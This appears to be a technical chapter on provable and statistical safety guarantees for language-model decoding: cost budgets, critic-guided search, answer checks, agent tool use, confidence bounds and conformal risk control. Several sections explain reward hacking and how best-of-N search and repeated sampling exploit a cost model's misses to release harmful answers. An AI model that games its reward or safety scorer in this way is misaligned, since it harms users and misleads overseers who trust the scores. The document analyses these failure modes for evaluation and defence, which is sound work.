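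$$\Delta\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\varepsilon+\frac{\gamma\,\delta\,n}{1-\gamma}\Big).$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, $n=100$, $\delta=0.001$ and $\varepsilon=0$, the bound is 990. A policy that exceeds the budget immediately incurs a penalty of 100 at every later step, for a discounted total of 9,900. If it did so in one episode out of ten, its expected penalty would be 990. The bound would therefore still hold if the latent model predicted no penalty for a policy that immediately exceeds the budget in 10% of episodes.

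Errors close to the bound can occur. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of overspending at each step, but its latent model assigns this zero probability. With no other costs, the predicted value is 0 and the true value is about 901, close to the limit of 990. The gap is this large because the 0.1% error applies at every step of the episode.

Raising the penalty doesn't help, because the bound grows with it. In this example, the bound can't rule out that up to $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, or 10%, of episodes overspend immediately, for any $n$. The safety theorem needs an infinite penalty, which makes the bound infinite unless $\delta$ is exactly zero.

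For text, $\delta$ is also a strict measure. If a latent model predicts with certainty that the remaining budget is 3.00 when the true value is 3.01, its transition error is the largest possible, $\delta=1$. Other measures, such as the Wasserstein distance, would count this as a small error. *DeepMDP* develops several notions of similarity between an MDP and a latent model built from neural networks, based on how well the model captures the dynamics and how useful its representation is.

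Bounds that use such distances need the value function to change gradually, but the penalty makes it jump. If the model predicts $z=0.01$ and the true value is $-0.01$, the prediction is off by only 0.02, but the agent receives the full penalty. Such a bound can support claims about helpfulness, where small errors have small effects, better than claims about staying within a budget.

### Whether different texts have different hidden states

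The counterexample with the cleaning products works only if two texts share a latent state. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that this almost never happens with the hidden states of a standard transformer, even if the latent state is only the last token's vector in the final layer. A map is injective if different inputs always have different outputs.

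The proof treats the model's weights as variables. For any two different prompts, the squared distance between the final vectors is a real-analytic function of the weights, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, such as a curve in a plane. The distance is not zero everywhere, because some choice of weights makes the last position attend almost entirely to the first token that differs. Random initial weights therefore have probability zero of making the two vectors equal. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the probability that any two of them have equal vectors is also zero.

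Nikolaou and colleagues prove that, with probability one, a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1 does not move the weights into the exceptional set. A step can stretch or bend the space of possible weights, but it can't squeeze a region with positive volume into a set of zero volume.

They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same final vector. For the GPT-2 and Gemma-3 families, the smallest distances between vectors were far above $10^{-6}$, the threshold for counting two vectors as the same. Their algorithm SIPIT also recovered exact prompts from hidden states. It tries possible first tokens until one reproduces the first hidden state, then repeats this for each later token. A text of 128 tokens needs at most about 4.1 million trials with a vocabulary of 32,000.

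SIPIT needs the hidden states at every position. Its developers have in mind cases such as a leaked key-value cache, so the algorithm suits the type of information that InferenceGuard uses. Recovery from the last vector alone is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for it to future work.

*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that transformers are not strictly invertible, because normalisation, attention and other components can give the same output for different inputs. A search over arbitrary numerical inputs for one that reproduces a model's output may return something that looks nothing like the original input. This is consistent with the injectivity theorem, which covers only inputs made of actual tokens. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* agrees that language models are invertible when inputs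 are restricted, and it counts a model as invertible if someone can find the inverse in practice.

The theorem has exceptions that matter for real systems. Nikolaou and colleagues name quantisation, which rounds numbers to save memory, and activation functions with sharp corners. Once texts are long enough, rounding forces some different texts to share the same single vector. A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each can take at most $2^{65{,}536}$ values, fewer than the number of possible texts of 4,400 tokens. Most of those texts are gibberish, so this doesn't show that two sensible texts will share a vector. The full cache avoids this limit because it grows with the text.

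Injectivity ensures that an exact latent cost exists, as Definition 4.1 requires, but not that a network can learn it. Good encryption is also injective, since the recipient can recover every message, but a network trained only on encrypted messages could hardly learn which of them were threats. The success of classifiers trained on hidden states suggests that these states are far more orderly than encrypted text, but that success is an empirical finding, and the theorem doesn't depend on it.

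Injectivity also does not make the latent cost smooth. Two hidden states 0.001 apart could belong to answers with costs of 0 and 8. The latent cost would then have to rise between them at a rate of 8,000 per unit of distance, and a small error in the critic would confuse the two answers. A guarantee for a learned critic would need a minimum distance between the hidden states of safe and unsafe texts, and some control over how the critic behaves between them.

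The result also doesn't apply to methods that edit hidden states, such as steering into a polytope. An edited vector may not correspond to any text, so we can't infer whether it is safe from the fact that different texts have different vectors.

### What the trained critic estimates

Theorem 1 concerns the lowest cost any policy could achieve from a partial answer. InferenceGuard's critic instead predicts what the base model would do, so the two can differ even if the critic makes no errors.

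Suppose the model can continue in two ways, A and B, both within budget. After A, the base model always ends with a reward of 3. After B, it ends with a reward of 10 in 20% of cases and 0 in the rest, for an average of 2. A critic for the base model therefore scores A higher, but an optimal value function scores B higher because an optimal policy could always choose the continuation with a reward of 10.

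For safety alone, an exact critic of the base model would be enough. Let $q(s)$ be the probability that the base model finishes the partial answer $s$ within budget, and let $\pi_0(y\mid s)$ be its next-token probabilities. Then

$$q(s)=\sum_y \pi_0(y\mid s)\,q(s\oplus y)\le\max_y q(s\oplus y).$$

The current text's probability $q$ of ending within budget is an average of $q$ over the possible next tokens, so at least one token has a $q$ no lower than the average. A decoder that always chooses the token with the highest $q$ therefore never lowers this probability. Once the answer is complete, $q$ is either 1 or 0. If $q$ started above 0, it must end at 1, so the finished answer is within budget.

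This argument holds only if the errors are very small. If every estimate is within $\eta$ of the truth, choosing the wrong token can lower $q$ by up to $2\eta$ at each step. With $q=0.7$ at the start and $\eta=0.001$, an answer of 128 tokens is still safe, because $q$ can't fall below 0.444 and must end at 0 or 1. Over 500 tokens, the possible loss is 1, so the guarantee no longer holds. A low average error is not enough either, because the limit $\eta$ must hold for every token the decoder considers, including those that are rare in the training data.

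InferenceGuard doesn't follow this rule, because it uses task cost to rank the sampled candidates that pass the critic's threshold. On Alpaca-7B, about 9% of its answers exceeded the budget. If a refusal would have fitted the budget in those cases, an optimal policy for a large enough penalty would have avoided all of these violations. The theorems therefore describe an ideal solution that the implemented search only approximates.

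### Checking the finished answer

The final check suggested earlier for InferenceGuard gives a guarantee for the scored text without any theorem about hidden states. Let $G(x,y)$ be the total safety cost of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $r$ be a fixed refusal with a cost of zero. The system returns

$$y_{\text{out}}=\begin{cases}y & \text{if } G(x,y)\le d,\\ r & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

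Every returned answer either passed the check or has a cost of zero, so its scored cost is within any nonnegative budget. This guarantee holds for every prompt, including jailbreaks, and for any language model or search method. It doesn't depend on a latent map, a penalty, an optimal policy or a well-trained critic.

On Alpaca-7B, the check would substitute refusals for the 9% of InferenceGuard answers that exceeded the budget and for about 70% of the unmodified model's answers.

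Sampling several answers before refusing reduces this loss, but how much depends on how the failures are spread across prompts. If every prompt had a 29.5% chance of an answer within budget, ten independent attempts would all fail only 3% of the time. If half of the prompts had a 58% chance and the other half a 1% chance, the average would be the same, but the system would refuse 45% of the time after ten attempts. A search guided by a critic is most valuable for prompts where acceptable answers exist but the base model rarely finds them.

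The check works only if the program scores the exact text that the user receives, after any translation or reformatting, and the refusal has a cost of zero for every prompt. A learned cost model could give "I can't help with that" a positive score after some unusual prompt, so the developer should either test the refusal with each prompt or assign it a cost of zero by rule. The rule makes sense only if the developer is confident that the refusal is harmless.

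If the cost model can score partial answers and costs are never negative, the program can check each token before displaying it, so the user doesn't have to wait for the complete answer. The program ends the answer when the next token's cost would exceed the remaining budget. This keeps the scored total within the budget if the end marker has no cost, but the answer may stop mid-sentence.

### Agents that use tools

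When a language model can run programs, search the web or send messages, the state of the decision process includes files, accounts and other people as well as the text. The result of a tool call depends on things outside the model, so the next state is random again.

Hidden states are then no longer sufficient, even if they preserve every word. Suppose an agent is about to delete a folder, and its transcript includes a record of a backup. The deletion has a cost of 0 if the backup is intact and 12 if someone has since erased it. The transcript and the hidden states are the same in both cases. This is the same problem as with the cleaning products, but a more detailed latent map can't solve it here because the missing fact is not in the text. The agent would have to check the backup first.

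*Safety Certificate Against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics* describes a related problem in control systems. Variables that the controller can't observe can make data collected in advance differ statistically from data seen during operation, even if the underlying mechanism hasn't changed. This can break methods that learn a safety certificate from data. The paper doesn't deal with language models, and its "latent variables" are unobserved facts rather than a network's activations. But an agent could face the same problem if it learned from recorded tool calls that people had chosen using information missing from the record.

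Randomness also makes it harder to choose a penalty. In ordinary text generation, a chosen sequence of tokens either exceeds the budget or doesn't, so a finite penalty is enough if it is larger than any possible gain from exceeding the budget. With tools, the agent can prefer a useful action that has a small chance of exceeding the budget, as in the earlier examples of finite penalties.

A tool call can do harm before there is a final output, so checking only the final output is not enough either. To satisfy an almost-sure constraint, the agent must apply McMahan and Zhu's rule for random costs before each call, and make the call only if its highest possible cost fits within the remaining budget.

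This check requires a reliable upper limit on the harm each tool can do. A developer can often provide one by restricting the tool, such as by letting a program read files but not change them, or by capping a payment. Without such restrictions, the worst possible outcome may exceed any reasonable budget, leaving the agent able to do almost nothing.

Searching over several candidates also becomes harder when actions can't be undone. A language model can write 128 versions of a sentence and discard 127 of them, but it can't take back emails it has sent. The agent can first try actions in a simulation or a copy of the system. The results carry over only if the copy behaves like the original, and a tool with random outputs may respond differently the second time.

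Finally, stopping may no longer be harmless. A refusal at the start of a conversation changes nothing outside it, whereas an agent that stops after moving half of a company's records to a new database may leave both databases unusable. Before each action, the agent must therefore verify that the remaining budget covers the action's worst result and a safe way to finish or undo the work afterwards.

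## Testing a safety claim against cost-model errors and small samples

A program that checks every finished answer can keep the scored cost within the budget every time, and this can be proved. Showing that the answers are harmless requires evidence from people who read them, because the cost model's scores may not match actual harm. Ji and colleagues guaranteed safe responses almost surely in the February 2025 abstract of their InferenceGuard paper, but limited the guarantee to the given cost model in the June 2025 version.

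### From missed harm to harmful answers

Suppose that 20% of a language model's candidate answers are harmful. The cost model misses 5% of these, giving them a score within the budget, and never rejects a harmless answer. Out of 1,000 candidates, 800 harmless and 10 harmful ones pass. All 810 accepted answers satisfy the budget, but about 1.2% of them are harmful. In general, the harmful share of accepted answers is

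$$\frac{hm}{hm+(1-h)(1-f)},$$

where $h$ is the harmful share of candidates, $m$ is the cost model's miss rate and $f$ is its false-alarm rate. If riskier prompts raised $h$ to 60%, the same cost model would let the harmful share rise to 7%. False alarms also raise it, because they remove harmless answers from the total. With $h$ back at 20% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, it would be 1.5%.

The miss rate is also an estimate. If annotators find 200 harmful answers and the cost model misses 10 of them, the estimated miss rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 8%. At 8%, about 2% of accepted answers would be harmful. The annotators' labels also contain errors, since people often disagree about harm.

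### How a search exploits the cost model's errors

The 1.2% figure applies to an answer drawn at random from those that pass. Best-of-N and InferenceGuard instead select answers with high rewards. If harmful answers that pass tend to have higher rewards than harmless ones, these methods return harmful answers more often than a random draw would. For example, detailed instructions might have a higher reward than a refusal.

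In the extreme case, any harmful answer that the check misses has a higher reward than every harmless one. Each candidate has a 1% chance of being harmful and passing the check, so a search over $N$ independent candidates returns a harmful answer with probability $1-0.99^N$, which is about 10% for ten candidates and 72% for 128. If harmful answers had lower rewards than harmless ones, searching over more candidates would make a harmful result less likely.

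Repeated sampling can defeat the check even if rewards play no role. Suppose a model gives only harmful answers to a certain prompt, and the cost model misses 5% of them. With one attempt, the system releases a harmful answer 5% of the time and otherwise refuses. With 128 attempts and independent errors, at least one harmful answer would pass 99.9% of the time. In practice, a cost model probably makes similar errors on similar texts, so extra attempts may raise the risk less than this. But InferenceGuard's second attempt avoids wording that the cost model has rejected, so a miss rate measured on the base model's ordinary answers may be too low for that attempt.

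Optimising an imperfect score can worsen the results it is meant to improve. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges and trained a second reward model on its labels. Optimising the second model's score eventually lowered the gold-standard score.

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, found the same pattern with two scores at once. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue everyday dialogues. One score measured how closely the model's reply matched the wording of a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. As either score rose, an average of other text-quality measures first improved and then declined. The best combination of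 the two scores differed from the values at which this average peaked for each score separately.

Moskovitz and colleagues then used Lagrange multipliers to stop training from pushing each score past its turning point, which improved the evaluation results. A developer needs some access to the true measure of quality to find the turning points. Moskovitz and colleagues used automatic measures in their evaluation because human ratings were too expensive.

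*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares reward hacking in Best-of-N and related methods to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated an item's value. Likewise, the reward model has often overrated the answer it scores highest.

For example, suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and match each answer's true value, except that the highest-scoring 1% of answers are worthless. If the candidate with the highest score is selected, its average true value rises from 0.49 with one candidate to 0.81 with ten, then falls to 0.27 with 128. Its average score keeps rising, from 0.5 to 0.99.

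Khalaf and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of methods, the true value has at most one turning point as the search intensifies. Their theorem also covers cases where the true value rises throughout, although they call reward hacking inevitable. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, uses answers with both proxy and true scores to find the best search intensity.

These studies measure quality, not how many harmful answers pass a cost limit, so they don't show how large the effect is for InferenceGuard. A developer can measure it by having people label answers from the complete system, using the search settings users will get. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly warns that a high reward-model score is not enough and recommends human judgments on held-out examples, adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks.

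### What zero observed violations proves

If each answer has a probability $p$ of violating a limit, $N$ independent answers contain no violation with probability $(1-p)^N$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/N}\approx\frac{3}{N}.$$

If $n$ independent trials produce no violations, the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate is about $3/n$, where the 3 comes from $\ln 20\approx3.0$. For the 500 pendulum episodes in which an augmented agent never exceeded its budget, the bound is 0.6%. For InferenceGuard's 100% result on Beaver-7B-v3, the bound is 0.09% if the result comes from one independent answer to each of the 3,400 test prompts. A violation rate of 0.09% would produce about 900 violations in a million answers. It would take about 3 million answers without a violation to support a rate of at most one in a million, and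 no finite test can prove that the rate is zero.

$N$ has to count independent trials. The 500 pendulum episodes came from five training runs, so they support a claim about those five policies. For a claim about how often training produces an unsafe policy, $N$ is 5 and the bound is 45%. Similarly, ten answers to each of 340 prompts are less informative than one answer to each of 3,400 prompts if most of the risk comes from a few prompts.

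InferenceGuard's 0.09% bound also applies only to the rate of answers that the cost model scored over budget, not to the rate of harmful answers. If a system already checks the score of every finished answer, its developer will learn more by having people read the accepted answers than by running more tests of the score.

The bound no longer applies if the distribution of prompts changes. Suppose a system fails on 5% of questions about medicines and never on anything else. If 1% of the test prompts are about medicines, the overall failure rate is 0.05%, and a test of 3,400 prompts has an 18% chance of finding no failure. If a pharmacy then uses the system and 40% of prompts are about medicines, the failure rate is 2%, more than 20 times the bound. People who look for prompts that a system handles badly also change the distribution, so a bound from ordinary prompts does not apply to adversarial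 ones.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Reading thousands of answers is expensive, so researchers often use a language model as the judge. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show how to correct for the judge's errors. People label a small set of answers, and the researchers use these labels to estimate the judge's true positive rate (TPR), the share of bad answers it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR), the share of good answers it flags. If a model's true failure rate is $\alpha$, the judge flags an average share of

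$$\alpha'=\text{FPR}+(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\,\alpha.$$

With a TPR of 90%, an FPR of 5% and a permitted failure rate of 5%, $\alpha'$ is 9.25%. The test then subtracts a margin for sampling error in the large judge-labelled set and in the estimates of TPR and FPR. With 10,000 judged answers and 1,000 human-labelled ones, of which 50 are bad, the margin is about 1.25 percentage points at a significance level of 5%. The model passes if the judge flags fewer than 8.0% of its answers.

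The same judge is little use for certifying a very low failure rate. For a limit of 0.1%, a model would pass only if the judge flagged no more than about 3.9% of its answers, but the judge would flag about 5% even if all of them were harmless. A safe model would normally fail the test, so the developer would need either a judge with far fewer false alarms or many more human labels.

Feng and colleagues tested the correction on Alpaca-7B's answers to SafeRLHF prompts, among other data. When the judge was reliable, the corrected test certified acceptable models considerably more often than a test that used only the human labels. They warn that their normal approximation may be inaccurate for rare failures and suggest using exact Clopper-Pearson bounds instead. They leave open how to handle disagreement among the human annotators.

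A judge can also withhold a verdict when it is unsure. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a judge that checks whether answers are correct first searches the web, then refers the case to a person if it is still uncertain. The method limits the error rate among the verdicts the judge gives, at a chosen confidence level. The share of cases referred also matters, because the judge could meet this limit by deciding only easy cases.

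### High-confidence constraints for learning from human feedback

A statistical test can also decide whether a trained model is released at all. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add such a test to Safe RLHF. Their method, HC-RLHF, uses the Seldonian framework, an approach from *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017). The user defines unsafe behaviour and a tolerated probability $\delta$, and the algorithm may return an unsafe model with at most that probability. It works as follows:

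1. Divide the prompts into a training set and a held-out safety set.
2. Train the language model to maximise reward under a pessimistic constraint, in which the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation must stay within the limit $d$.
3. Generate answers to the $m$ held-out prompts and calculate an upper confidence bound on the average cost.
4. Return the model if the bound is at most $d$. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

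With a sample average of $\bar C$ and a sample standard deviation of $\sigma_C$, the model passes if

$$\bar C+t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\frac{\sigma_C}{\sqrt m}\le d.$$

Here $t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}$ is a quantile of Student's t-distribution, about 1.28 for $\delta=0.1$ and a large sample. Suppose $d=0$, the average cost is −0.2 and the standard deviation is 5. With 4,000 held-out prompts, the bound is about −0.10, so the model passes. With 400, the bound is about 0.12, so the algorithm returns no model.

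The pessimistic constraint makes a model more likely to pass the held-out test, but the guarantee comes from the test itself and applies to one run of the algorithm. If a developer tested ten unsafe models on separate samples, and each had a 10% chance of passing by luck, there would be a 65% chance that at least one passed.

The proof assumes that samples are independent and that their mean is normally distributed. Normality is a reasonable approximation for large samples unless costs have extreme outliers. Hoeffding's inequality avoids the normality assumption if costs are bounded, but it needs a larger margin. If costs ranged over 40 points, the margin for 4,000 prompts would be 0.68 instead of 0.10. Chittepu and colleagues also assume that prompts have the same distribution in training and deployment.

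HC-RLHF still limits only the average score, as Safe RLHF does, so safe answers can offset harmful ones. Its zero point is also less meaningful than in Safe RLHF, because Chittepu and colleagues train their cost model only on comparisons and leave out the terms that tie zero to the boundary between safe and harmful answers.

In 30 trials with $\delta=0.1$ and a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, the algorithm never returned a model that exceeded the limit on a large held-out dataset. If the trials were independent, zero failures in 30 gives a 95% upper bound of 9.5% on the failure rate, just below the 10% that $\delta$ allows. But the trials drew their training data by resampling, so they may not have been fully independent. Every candidate passed the safety test, so the experiment didn't measure how well the test rejects unsafe models.

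Another experiment tested Safe RLHF and HC-RLHF on Llama3.2-3B at limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, with 4,000 prompts in the safety set. Safe RLHF met the first three limits and HC-RLHF met all five, but each result came from a single trial. When GPT-4 compared answers to 100 other prompts, it rated HC-RLHF's answer less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46% of cases and more harmful in 29%.

### Conformal risk control

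Conformal risk control, a method by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, leaves the language model unchanged and uses labelled examples to choose how strict a filter should be. According to *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025), which applies it to language models, each example needs a loss between 0 and some maximum $B$ that never rises as the filter gets stricter. For a safety filter, the loss could be 1 if the system releases a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. With $n$ examples and losses $L_i(\theta)$ at strictness $\theta$, the method chooses the least strict setting for which

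$$\frac{1}{n+1}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i(\theta)+B\Big)\le\alpha.$$

The extra $B$ assigns the next prompt the worst possible loss. With 999 examples and a target of $\alpha=1\%$, the filter may release at most nine harmful answers in calibration. With a target of 0.1%, it may release none, and no setting would qualify for that target with fewer than 999 examples.

The method guarantees that the expected loss on a new prompt is at most $\alpha$ if the new prompt and the calibration examples are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. The guarantee doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution or the accuracy of the cost model. A poor cost model only makes the filter refuse more often. If people supply the labels, the guarantee covers harm as they judge it.

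The condition on the loss can fail when a system searches for an alternative after rejecting an answer. A stricter filter might wrongly reject a harmless first candidate, and the system might then release a second one whose harm the cost model missed. The loss would rise from 0 to 1, so the standard guarantee would not apply.

The expected loss is also an average over possible calibration samples, and an unlucky sample can make the setting too lenient. *IntroConformal* (2026), which filters false claims from answers about images, uses a stricter version that keeps the risk below $\alpha$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. It uses Hoeffding's inequality to compute an upper confidence bound on the risk and requires that bound to meet the target. This can take many more examples. Even with no observed losses, Hoeffding's inequality needs about 15,000 examples to show that the risk is below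 1% with 95% confidence, while the $3/N$ bound for yes-or-no outcomes needs about 300.

In *IntroConformal*, a response has zero loss if the filter removes all of its claims, so a system that refuses everything would satisfy any target. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) argues that filtering finished text often leaves answers incomplete or unhelpful, and instead tries to shift the model's sampling towards useful answers.

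*CORA* (2026) applies conformal risk control to agents that operate mobile phone apps, to limit the rate of harmful actions among those the agent executes. It notes that dependence between successive steps and changes in the data make this harder. An early mistake can put an agent in a situation where further mistakes are more likely, so 50 actions from one task are not equivalent to one action from each of 50 tasks.

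### What a report of a safety test should include

The following invented report gives a reader enough information to judge a claim about a system with a cost budget:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Budget | Limit of 10 on every answer, no discounting, negative costs set to zero |
| Cost model and its error rates | Named version; missed 10 of 200 harmful answers and rejected 24 of 800 harmless ones |
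| Sample size | 3,000 independent prompts from one month of use, one answer each |
| Violations and their severity | No answer over budget; people judged three harmful: two insults and one dangerous dosage |
| Refusal rate | 480 of 3,000 prompts, including 90 of 2,500 harmless requests |
| Response length | Median of 180 tokens, against 220 without the constraint |

Three harmful answers in 3,000 give a 95% upper bound of 0.26% on the rate of harmful answers. The rate alone doesn't distinguish an insult from a dosage that could kill someone, so the report has to describe the harm as well as count it. If any answers exceeded the budget, the report should also give their costs, because a cost of 11 and a cost of 60 each count as one violation.

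Refusals affect how to interpret the harm rate. If the system had refused 2,700 prompts, the same three harmful answers would be 1% of the 300 it answered. Length also matters because a system can reduce its accumulated cost by writing less, as ARGS did when it selected tokens by safety cost.
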